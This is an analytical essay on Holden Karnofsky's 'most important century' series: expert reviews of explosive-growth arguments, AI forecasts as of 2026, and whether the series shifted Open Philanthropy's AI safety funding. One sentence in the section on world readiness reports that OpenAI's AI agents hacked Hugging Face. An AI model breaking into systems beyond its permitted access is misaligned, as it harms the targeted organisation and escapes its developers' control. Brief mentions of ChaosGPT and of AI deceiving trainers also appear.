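He also expected people's spending to shift towards whatever AI was worst at improving. Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year for one product and 10% for another, and people spend half their money on each. Average growth is 30%. But people want only so much of the first product, so as it gets cheaper, they spend a smaller share of their money on it. Once that share falls to a tenth, average growth is only 14%. Vollrath pointed out that refrigerators have become cheap, and people have spent the savings on holidays and surgery rather than on more refrigerators.

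Davidson answered that the average person in the world earns about a sixth of what the average American does, so the economy could grow a great deal before people ran out of things to buy. Vollrath called this a good counter-argument. He also agreed that people might always want better health, which would give them a reason to keep building AI researchers. He was open to the possibility that demand would take decades or centuries to stop growth, but he did not revise his 0%.

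Gaggl was more favourable. He spent about seven hours on the review and found Davidson's assessment "quite reasonable". He wasn't sure that growth would exceed 30% but saw no reason to rule it out. He questioned how long such growth could last. He assumed that nobody could consume more than $4 billion a year, roughly the amount by which Bill Gates's wealth had grown in a year. At 30% growth, average income would rise from about $23,000 to $4 billion in 46 years, and there might then be little point in growing further.

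### Who described the reviews correctly?

In 2022 the Future Fund announced a prize for arguments that would change its mind about AI. Under the announcement, a commenter quoted Karnofsky's remark that the hypothesis had survived and replied that many of the reviewers strongly disagreed with the reports. The commenter classed all three reviews of the report on past effort as strongly negative, along with Jones's and Vollrath's reviews of the growth report. By this the commenter meant that anyone who agreed with them would not base decisions on the reports in the way that Karnofsky did. Nor would they do so in the way that Nick Beckstead, who led the Future Fund, did. (Beckstead was not a newcomer to the reports, since he had prompted Davidson to write the one on past effort.)

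Davidson replied that the commenter had made the reviews sound worse than they were. He said that Hájek, Strasser and Halpern had criticised the precision of his estimate but had not argued that it was too high. He conceded that Jones and Vollrath thought explosive growth much less likely than he did, but pointed out that Jones had also called the report balanced and admirably clear.

Davidson is right about Halpern, who thought the estimate as reasonable as any other, and the passage quoted from Hájek and Strasser doesn't call it too high either. The commenter has a better case with Hanson, who distrusted the kind of estimate that Karnofsky took from the report. The commenter is also right about Jones and Vollrath. Jones praised how well Davidson had explained the question, which doesn't imply agreement with his answer. Another person in the thread dismissed Jones's doubts as "intuitions",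 which ignores several pages of argument. But the commenter quoted only Jones's and Vollrath's opening statements, and both conceded points after Davidson replied.

Davidson said that the reviews had helped Open Philanthropy move from worrying that it had missed something big to knowing why some experts still disagreed. This description is more accurate than Karnofsky's. Potlogea and Ho wrote in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that the debate had shown "no sign of convergence". The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, while others thought the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year.

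Karnofsky could say in his defence that the reviewers examined parts of his argument, and that his conclusion did not depend on every part. Vollrath's objection, for instance, is mostly about measured output. Karnofsky told a reader that he expected progress fast enough to produce something like digital people, which could happen while everyone worked less and the economy hardly grew. Jones's bottlenecks are harder to answer because they would slow research too. Karnofsky also told the reader that, from economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5% to 10%. Most of his confidence came from evidence about AI.

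These are reasonable answers, but someone who read only that the hypothesis had survived would not have known there were objections to answer. Two of the three academic economists whose reviews the commenter discussed thought explosive growth very unlikely, and one of them thought so even if AI could do every job. Karnofsky linked to their reviews, but he still gave readers a more favourable impression than the reviews justify.

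### What does "most important" mean?

Another critic had read drafts of the series as a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Open Philanthropy had helped to fund his work. He objected that Karnofsky never explains what would make one century more important than another. Without a measure of importance, or a test that any century could pass or fail, nobody can compare two centuries and a sceptic can't show where the argument goes wrong. The phrase "could be the most important" makes this worse, because many readers will agree with it while disagreeing about every precise version.

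Karnofsky defines "most important century" on a separate page. In one of his two senses, this is the most important century because humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. The critic thought this confused a definition with an argument, like saying that 4 is the most important number because it equals 2 + 2. The critic overstates the problem, because the claim could turn out to be false, and people in 2100 will be able to check whether humans are still in charge. But Karnofsky's definition doesn't establish that this change would matter more than the invention of farming, or more than anything that happens later.

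A reader of the essay on the burden of proof had made a similar point, that even if AI transforms the world this century, later centuries could bring changes just as large. Earlier centuries might also have been more important, if the world wars or the Cold War offered better chances to influence how AI would develop. The reader suggested saying that this century would bring more change than the whole period since some earlier date.

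Karnofsky replied that he had tried to keep the two claims separate and had given them different probabilities. He thought earlier generations had mattered less because the effects of their actions on AI were too chaotic for anyone to predict. He had considered a phrase like "extraordinarily important century", but thought it would not show most readers how strong the claim was. He accepted that the series could be right about the stakes even if "most important" turned out to be false. He calls the phrase a wake-up call on the page of definitions.

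This defence works well for a title, but less well for a thesis that Karnofsky had invited people to refute. If someone shows that another century will probably matter more, he can give up the literal claim and keep everything he wanted readers to conclude from it. The critic suspected that Karnofsky had kept the phrase partly out of a fundraiser's habit of overselling a cause, but had no evidence beyond the tone of the essays, which did not ask for money.

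The critic was sometimes unfair himself. He began by accusing Karnofsky of claiming to examine the hypothesis with as much rigour as possible. As a commenter pointed out, Karnofsky had used those words to describe a mindset he developed at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, not his blog posts.

The literal claim also affects how strong Karnofsky's evidence needs to be. Another commenter started from odds of 1 in 10 million, which Karnofsky had mentioned for a civilisation that lasts billions of years, and calculated how strong the evidence must be to reach a probability of about 1 in 5. That probability is odds of 0.25 to 1, so the evidence has to be 0.25 ÷ 0.0000001 = 2.5 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Starting from the 1 in 1,000 that Karnofsky calculated for a century in which humanity launches a galactic civilisation reduces that figure to about 250.

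A lot therefore depends on whether Karnofsky is justified in using the higher starting point. The critic thought Karnofsky was mostly appealing to a feeling that we live in a wild time, when anything might happen. The critic also pointed out that uncertainty about when AI will arrive makes very late dates more likely as well as early ones. This is a fair criticism of some passages, but it ignores the specific reasons Karnofsky also gives, such as how recently AI research began.

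### When no single step looks wrong

The critic also used an argument from Philip Trammell, an economist who had reviewed a draft of Davidson's growth report in depth. In his blog post "But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?", Trammell considers a conclusion that depends on a long series of plausible-seeming but loosely argued steps.

Suppose an argument has ten steps, and at each one a tenth of the remaining readers decide that it is wrong and stop. About 35% of readers (0.9¹⁰) reach the end, and all of them believe the argument. Each sceptic objected to a step that 90% of the people who considered it accepted. The believers will therefore feel very secure, although almost two thirds of all readers rejected the argument. Trammell concludes that believers should give some weight to the number of people who disagree, even if each person's reason sounds mistaken.

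Davidson's reviewers fit this pattern quite well. Halpern objected to using a single probability, and Hanson objected to the shape of the model. Jones expected bottlenecks to hold growth back much more than Davidson did, and Vollrath doubted that people would want so much more output. Davidson had an answer to each. Karnofsky could truthfully have said that no single objection had defeated the hypothesis, but if Trammell's argument is right, he might have been able to say that even if the hypothesis were false.

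Trammell's argument can't show that the hypothesis is false, since people also give up on long arguments that are correct. The sceptics' disagreement is much stronger evidence against the conclusion if they stopped at a step they found unconvincing than if they stopped because the conclusion sounded silly. Karnofsky suspected that some experts found the whole subject too silly to engage with. The commenter who had quoted the reviews thought the Future Fund's prize was unlikely to attract these people, because nobody had shown them a case in which a critical review had changed the funder's mind.

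## How have the forecasts held up by late 2026?

Nobody can judge Karnofsky's forecasts yet, because the earliest is for 2036. But he also claimed that AI would take over research, that growth would then accelerate, and that the world wasn't ready. Five years of AI progress provide substantial evidence about some of these claims and almost none about others.

### Forecasters now expect AI sooner

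In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She also gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The change for 2036 roughly tripled the odds, from about 0.18 to 1 to about 0.54 to 1. This means she treated what she had learned since 2020 as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

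Her main reason was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers could then build the rest. If they worked ten times as fast as human developers, they could build an AI scientist in one year instead of ten. So part of her revision reflects an easier target rather than faster progress.

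Her other reasons included that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much useful computation as she had assumed, and that deep learning had kept improving as developers used more computation. She also worried that her critics were unrepresentative. For two years people had told her that her dates were too late, and hardly anyone had told her they were too early, although most economists and AI researchers would probably have called them too early.

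The biggest error in Cotra's 2020 report was its estimate of algorithmic progress, the part she had researched least. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a comparison by John Crox, who checked Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and hardware prices, but they had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%.

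The growth rate matters a great deal when the gap is this large. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor was about 300 billion times the computation used to train GPT-3. Closing that gap takes about 21 years at a constant 3.6-fold growth a year, and about 11 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's later model, the model predicted AGI in 2030. The anchors that Yudkowsky had attacked mattered much less than the growth rate, since keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days barely changes Cotra's result.

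### What the 2026 forecasts are about

Forecasts made since then cover a wide range of dates, partly because they are about different events. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives an earlier date from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a later one from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI.

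| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI is smarter than almost all people at almost everything | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | The same | Median mid-2030 |
| Erdil | AI can do all remote work | Median 2045 |
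| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI brings about a "qualitatively different future" | About 50% by 2060 |

The automated coder is a much lower bar than Karnofsky's PASTA. A company could reach it and still need people to decide which experiments to run, whereas PASTA would have to make those decisions too. The group's second milestone, an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is closer to PASTA and in some ways more demanding. Both men's medians for it also became earlier by about a year and a half. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, whereas Karnofsky was forecasting what would actually happen. The gap between 2028 and 2060 therefore overstates the disagreement.

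The later update also explains a simple way to get such a date. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that an automated coder corresponds to 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

The answer depends heavily on the starting uplift. A study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives about 44 months. Starting from 4, the average that Anthropic's employees reported in an April 2026 survey, it gives 13 months. The five-month doubling time is also a judgement. It is based partly on Anthropic's surveys, where reported uplift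 rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the 1.25 was a median among heavy users and the 4 was an average.

The group got similar dates by extrapolating AI companies' revenue and METR's measurements, which made it somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

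Still, Karnofsky's "more than 10%" by 2036 now looks cautious. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the update, gives an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035, even after lowering his model's figure because it felt overconfident. Erdil's date is the latest of the recent ones in the table, but it is 15 years earlier than Karnofsky's even-odds date, and for an arguably harder event. Even the sceptics about very short timelines don't expect a long wait. Two Redwood Research pieces show this. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, but *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE is software engineering) expects faster progress in 2026 than in 2025.

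These forecasters are not independent, though. Kokotajlo chose his doubling time partly by deferring to Lifland, and he, Lifland and Cotra all commented on a draft of the first Redwood article. Their revisions show that people who already took the argument seriously now take it more seriously. That supports Karnofsky's forecast, but less than the same revisions from independent forecasters would.

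### How much research can AI do?

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said that as of July 2025, AI systems could not do research and development as well as a good human team, even with plenty of resources and help. He thought the best warning sign would be AI that could do AI research. This is also the easiest sign to measure, because AI companies try to automate their own work every day, while he knew of nobody making the same effort in robotics. The 2021 series was about automating science in general, so Karnofsky, like Cotra, was now watching for something narrower that would probably come first.

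On software, progress since then has been faster than even Cotra expected. She now works at METR, which measures AI systems' "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, and she predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In a later post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The 12-hour estimate was already very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours. Of the test's 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

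Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives several reasons not to read too much into these numbers. The tasks are well specified and computers can check the answers automatically, which makes them unusually good material for training. METR times people who have never seen the software, and an employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth as long. METR's rule of thumb for tasks at the 50% level is that a system always solves about a third, sometimes solves another third, and never solves the rest. More attempts help with the tasks it sometimes solves, but a company still needs people for those it never solves.

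The most direct evidence that AI is automating AI research comes from Anthropic, and all of it is self-reported. According to Wiblin's summary, Anthropic said in 2026 that Claude writes 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Anthropic also looked at cases where its researchers had chosen a direction they later thought was wrong, and found that its Mythos model would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, the model did better only 20% of the time. In both cases, other AI systems judged which direction was better.

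Writing code is only part of research. If it took up half of a researcher's time, producing it instantly would only double the researcher's speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Mathematics offers some evidence about the harder part, having new ideas. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly the same distance apart. The model worked through the possible ways to disprove the conjecture and used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Few mathematicians had tried to disprove it, because most thought it was true.

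Karnofsky's claim that AI would automate research has gained support, mostly in software and mathematics, but PASTA does not exist. In January 2026 Cotra thought that if an AI company fired its technical staff and left the work to AI, progress would basically stop. She defined full automation as the point where firing them would slow progress by less than 25%, and gave it a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year. She considered it much more likely within three to five years.

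### Has growth begun to accelerate?

The world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year, but Karnofsky didn't predict that it would reach that rate by now. He argued that explosive growth would follow PASTA, AI that can automate scientific and technological research, so ordinary growth in 2026 is no evidence against him. His claim would look doubtful if AI took over research and growth then stayed at about 3% for a decade.

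AI companies' own revenue is growing explosively. According to Wiblin, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year in May 2026, and its revenue over the previous five and a half months had grown at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that pace, it would equal today's world output in early 2028. Karnofsky made the same kind of calculation in "This Can't Go On", and in both cases it mainly shows that the trend has to end. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, which is less than 0.2% of world output.

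A rise in national growth figures would be hard to interpret. Wiblin puts the industry's investment in AI at perhaps $600 billion in 2026. Data centre construction adds to measured output in the year it happens, even if the AI never makes anyone more productive, so a construction boom could be mistaken for the start of Davidson's feedback loop.

One link in that loop is visible, as companies spend the money they earn from AI on chips that run more AI. Total computing power available for AI is tripling every year, but renting a chip from 2022 cost 50% more in July 2026 than the previous December, apparently because demand has grown even faster. The number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. Benjamin Jones, one of Davidson's reviewers, had emphasised this sort of physical bottleneck.

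Davidson's argument also needs AI that can start companies and run factories, and early attempts have been unimpressive. Andon Labs put an AI system in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The system hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and in two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés run by people fail too. In AA-Briefcase, a test that simulates a month of office work, the best model met all of a task's requirements only about 3% of the time. Wiblin thinks AI is getting better at such messy work, but says nobody can yet tell whether its performance there is catching up with its performance on clean, checkable tasks.

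A smaller feedback loop might start first, within AI research. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if AI matched human researchers one for one, he would put even odds on the next six to twelve months bringing as much progress as the previous several years. He imagined a company suddenly hiring a million copies of its best few dozen researchers. Without more chips, they could not run many more experiments, but companies pay enormous salaries for such people and would presumably find useful work for them. He accepted that ideas get harder to find, but thought the number of new researchers would outweigh this.

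The evidence so far is inconclusive. On Anthropic's own index of AI capabilities, Mythos represented about six months of ordinary progress in three months. Over the next two months, while Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research, progress returned to its previous rate. Wiblin suspects that the jump came from training an unusually large model. An AI researcher told Wiblin that, thanks to better software, some work that took a year during the researcher's doctorate a decade ago now takes an afternoon. Such gains seem only to have kept progress steady, which fits the view that the problems are getting harder. But people still had to operate that software, and full automation would remove that limit.

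### Is the world any readier?

When Wiblin asked in 2025 how far the world was from a rational response to advanced AI, Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of it "pretty close to a 0" out of 10. He said companies were racing to build what could be only the second species ever able to invent its own technology. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that people were "utterly unprepared" for the most extreme outcomes, though she thought these unlikely that year. Their opinions are a weak test of Karnofsky's 2021 claim that the world was not ready, because both had held them for a long time and he never said what being ready would look like.

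In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A year earlier, Karnofsky had ranked cyberattacks as the least compelling of the usual categories of AI risk. He was talking about catastrophic damage, which is a much higher threshold, but the hack is still a bad sign for companies' control of their own systems. The AI Futures Project judges that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is yet secure against current AI agents. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development, which suggests that those tools don't yet exist.

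Some things have improved. In 2021 Karnofsky complained that no field of experts studied when transformative AI would arrive, and several groups now publish forecasts and check their old ones against events. He also listed 39 projects he wanted people to work on, including training deceptive models to study them and stockpiling better masks for pandemics. He said that five years earlier funders had mostly needed people who could start an organisation from a vague idea, whereas someone worried about AI could now look through job listings and apply. He put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity stays reckless. His wife's stake in Anthropic gives him a large financial interest in the company's success.

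## Did the essays change what Open Philanthropy's main donors funded?

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz are the obvious people to check for evidence that the series persuaded wealthy donors to spend more on AI safety. They had billions of dollars to give away, and Karnofsky was already advising them. But they had been funding this work since 2015, six years before the series, so any effect would have to show up as a change in their existing spending.

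Some of the early grants were large. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. By that October it had given about $7.5 million for work on AI risk, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a news article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. It also gave $30 million to OpenAI more than four years before the series. Karnofsky's Dwarkesh Podcast interview has a segment on whether he regretted that grant.

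OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about fourteen months after the last of the 2021 essays. Donors who gave more to AI safety after that could have been reacting to ChatGPT. Because grants also take time to investigate, there was only a short period in which the essays could have raised spending before ChatGPT became another possible explanation.

### The spending record

Open Philanthropy published its grants in a database, so readers can add them up by year. But Berger (2025) warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. The totals also depend on which grants count as AI safety.

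*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an outside analysis, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 for the 107 grants listed in the database under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The line rises by about $9 million a year, in 2020 dollars, but accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the totals.

A second outside estimate, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2024 at $63.6 million. Longterm Wiki (2026) quotes the same overview as saying that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2017, or 12% of everything it gave. If both figures use the same definition, the average for 2017 to 2023 was

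(336 − 63.6) ÷ 7 ≈ $39 million a year

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists what one small programme received in single years around the series. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's own broad totals, which begin in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives its narrower figures for technical research.

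| Period | Amount | What the figure includes | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 to October 2016 | $7.5 million in total | All grants on AI risk, including about $1.2 million for the 2015 research competition | Lifeboat Foundation |
| 2017–2023 | About $39 million a year on average | AI safety grants, as counted by an outsider | Calculated from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
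| 2019 | $2.3 million | The AI fellowship only | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | $2.3 million | The AI fellowship only | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | $1.0 million | The AI fellowship only | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | $1.8 million | The AI fellowship only | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical safety research | Coefficient Giving |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | AI safety grants, as counted by an outsider | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
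| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical safety research | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |

The largest of the three figures for 2024 is almost four times the smallest, seemingly mostly because they cover different work. Fieldbuilding, for example, includes training programmes and career advice for people who want to enter the field. On the funder's own figures, the broad total doubled from 2024 to 2025 and spending on technical research grew 3.4 times. Comparing the outside count for 2024 with the broad total for 2025 would make the increase look more than fivefold.

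The recent totals also don't exactly match what Tuna and Moskovitz spent, because they count commitments, including multi-year grants such as $68 million to Epoch AI over three years. They may also include money from other donors, who supplied about a fifth of everything Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 across all causes.

### What should the record look like if the essays mattered?

If the essays caused new spending, the total should have risen above its earlier trend starting around 2022, but there is no sign of this by 2024. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* extends the 2015–2021 trend line to $105 million in 2025, which implies about $96 million in 2024. The outside count for 2024 is a third lower, even before adjusting for inflation. The two counts may not include the same grants, so this doesn't show that spending fell below the trend, but a large effect from the essays should have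 been visible. The fellowship received more in 2022 than in 2021, but less than in 2019 or 2020.

The essays may instead have explained spending that Open Philanthropy had already decided on. If so, spending should have been rising before 2021, with no change in trend when the series came out, which roughly matches the figures. This explanation also fits Karnofsky's remark to Wiblin in 2021 that his team was already making very large decisions based on reasoning it had never properly written up. Open Philanthropy later listed the series among writings that explain why it has "long supported" work on AI risk.

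The essays could also have kept support for AI safety steady inside Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's colleagues in global health could reasonably have asked why so much money was going to a speculative danger, and a clear public argument might have addressed their concern. The yearly funding totals would then look about the same as if the essays had only explained existing decisions. To tell the difference, we would need to find a time when somebody wanted to cut the AI budget and learn whether the essays helped protect it.

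The essays could have made Tuna and Moskovitz more willing to spend without increasing what Open Philanthropy actually spent, so the slow growth up to 2024 doesn't prove that the essays persuaded nobody. Berger wrote in March 2025 that Open Philanthropy had increased its spending on technical safety too slowly. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. He also thought the organisation had been slow to notice that better AI was making the research more useful. He did not say that the donors were holding back money.

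A lack of conviction among the staff doesn't explain the slow growth either. Cotra, who managed grants for technical research until 2024, had brought her own forecast forward in 2022.

### What the donors say changed their minds

In a 2026 interview with Stanford University's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health and development, where the work felt tangible. She was glad that colleagues were working on AI safety but did not fully share their sense of urgency. She came to share it as AI kept improving. She credited the accumulating evidence of progress and her trust in the colleagues closest to the subject, and said it "wasn't a single argument" that changed her mind.

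This is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against the idea that the series converted her. But she was recalling a gradual change about five years after the essays, and people are often poor judges of what persuaded them. A reader of the series might also have found later progress in AI more alarming because she already had an explanation of where it could lead, without ever thinking of the essays as the cause.

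Her trust in colleagues is harder to interpret, because Karnofsky was one of the most senior of them until he left in 2024. If she trusted his judgement, his reasoning influenced her indirectly, whether or not any particular essay convinced her. But he could advise the couple without publishing anything, so this influence may not have depended on the essays.

Moskovitz told a similar story in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded on 10 October 2025. He had invested in the AI company Vicarious in 2012, around the time he and Tuna began donating in circles close to the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can. Many of them were worried about AI, but Moskovitz thought the danger was "sci-fi". He assumed developers would keep a powerful system disconnected from the outside world and turn it off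 if anything went wrong.

Those assumptions looked foolish to him once he saw what developers did. They connected their systems to the internet almost immediately, and they left security controls out of their demonstrations to make them more impressive. He had also expected that nobody would give an AI a destructive goal, but somebody created ChaosGPT, a program instructed to destroy the world.

Moskovitz had also doubted that the technology would get very far. At the time of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, he was saying that such systems couldn't do maths and would never scale. He later reviewed his predictions and found he had been "totally wrong". By 2025 he expected very powerful AI soon, which he said was part of why he had stepped down as chief executive of Asana.

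He sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers about AI but, while running a company, lacked the time to develop his side of the argument. He also had other sources of information, including his role as an observer on Anthropic's board. He said he had watched AI develop "over the past five years" and concluded that he had to focus on it. The series was published during that period, so it could have had some influence, but he attributed his change of focus to what he had seen AI do.

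Both donors paid for AI safety work long before they felt strongly about it. In 2019 Moskovitz doubted that language models would amount to much, yet Good Ventures had been funding research on the dangers of advanced AI for four years. This makes it less likely that they needed a persuasive essay to increase their AI budget. They had set up an organisation to find important problems that others neglected, and let its staff act on ideas that Tuna, at least, didn't find intuitive.

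In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz credited one adviser's work with shaping fourteen years of the couple's giving, particularly on AI and farm animals, causes he thought other advisers would probably not have mentioned. This supports the view that advice mattered a great deal, but the comment is about fourteen years of advice rather than the effect of a few months of blog posts.

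### Berger's change of mind

Berger read the series in draft. In his March 2026 letter as chief executive of Coefficient Giving, he wrote that he had at first doubted that the AI work was as important, or as likely to succeed, as his colleagues believed. In each of the last few years he had half expected AI progress to slow, but it continued. He now considers continued fast progress the most likely outcome.

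Berger worked closely with Karnofsky and had read his argument early, but for several years afterwards he still thought progress might soon slow. He may have found other parts of the series convincing, though he does not discuss the series in the letter. If the essays had settled the question for him in 2021, he would have had less reason to be surprised by the progress of 2025.

### Why the money increased after 2024

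The largest increase in funding came years after the essays. According to Coefficient Giving, its technical team decided early in 2025 that more capable AI had made safety ideas easier to test in experiments, and that researchers now mostly needed money and more people rather than promising research directions. The team published a list of the research it wanted to fund and simplified its approval process. It had planned to give applicants at least $40 million. Over the whole year, it gave $157 million through more than 200 grants.

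In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could absorb more money later. But later that year, Coefficient Giving announced that it had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving.

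Open Philanthropy's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking said that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, and that she does too. She mentioned AI's rapid progress, especially in writing software, the extraordinary revenue growth of AI companies, and her own daily use of AI. She also wanted the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. None of these reasons depends on the series, although someone who had already accepted Karnofsky's argument would probably have taken them more seriously.

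She also credited three colleagues who had worked on these problems for many years "before the rest of the world caught up". One was Luke Muehlhauser, whose history of AI forecasts Karnofsky had used in the series. Staff who had believed in the danger early could spend much more once the money, evidence and grantees were available. If the essays helped to recruit or keep such people, they could have affected spending in 2026 without changing the donors' minds.

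### The 2023 essay contest

Open Philanthropy also tried to find out whether written arguments could change its own views. In March 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on AI, partly to replace the competition the Future Fund had abandoned when FTX collapsed (Open Philanthropy 2023). Entrants could address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability, given AGI by 2070, that humanity then suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control.

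An anonymous panel of staff judged the entries. Two thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and the other third on how well it clarified the ideas involved. An essay could win by changing how uncertain a judge was, or by identifying a disagreement that deserved more research, even if it didn't move the judge's best estimate.

At the start, the judges' probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their probabilities for catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Open Philanthropy still said that its published work, including Karnofsky's, broadly represented the panel's views, so people could apparently agree with the series and differ tenfold on the danger.

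This spread also helps to explain why a good essay might not affect grants. Suppose a research programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by one hundredth of its current size. A judge who puts the risk at 50% would expect the programme to lower it by 0.5 percentage points, and one who puts it at 5% would expect a reduction of 0.05 points. Even the smaller reduction could be worth a great deal of money if the catastrophe would be bad enough. A critic could therefore persuade a judge to lower their estimate from 50% to 5% and still leave much of the case for funding intact.

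The contest received 135 entries, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). At least four of the six winning entries argued against common reasons for expecting advanced AI soon or fearing it. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize for arguing that financial markets are not pricing in advanced AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", meaning a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems will by default deceive the people training them, and Michael Cohen argued that training AI to imitate people is probably safe.

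Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a 2022 forecasting tournament, calling the report "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The institute already had ties to Open Philanthropy, which had recommended $6.3 million in grants for its future research in December 2022, though none of that money paid for the tournament.

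The prizes are good evidence that the staff were willing to reward people who disagreed with them, but there is much less evidence that the staff changed their minds. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that they sometimes liked an essay because it clearly stated a conclusion they rejected. He thought another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. He did not report that any judge had revised a probability, although most of the score was supposed to measure such revisions. He also did not mention any grant that Open Philanthropy would now make or refuse.

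In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a later essay on strategy, Berger and Oehlsen recalled that the institute's paper had "strongly challenged our thinking at the time". They described it as the winner of the contest's top prize, although Schukraft had said the award was separate, and they did not say how their thinking had changed.

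## Which other funders did the essays reach and influence?

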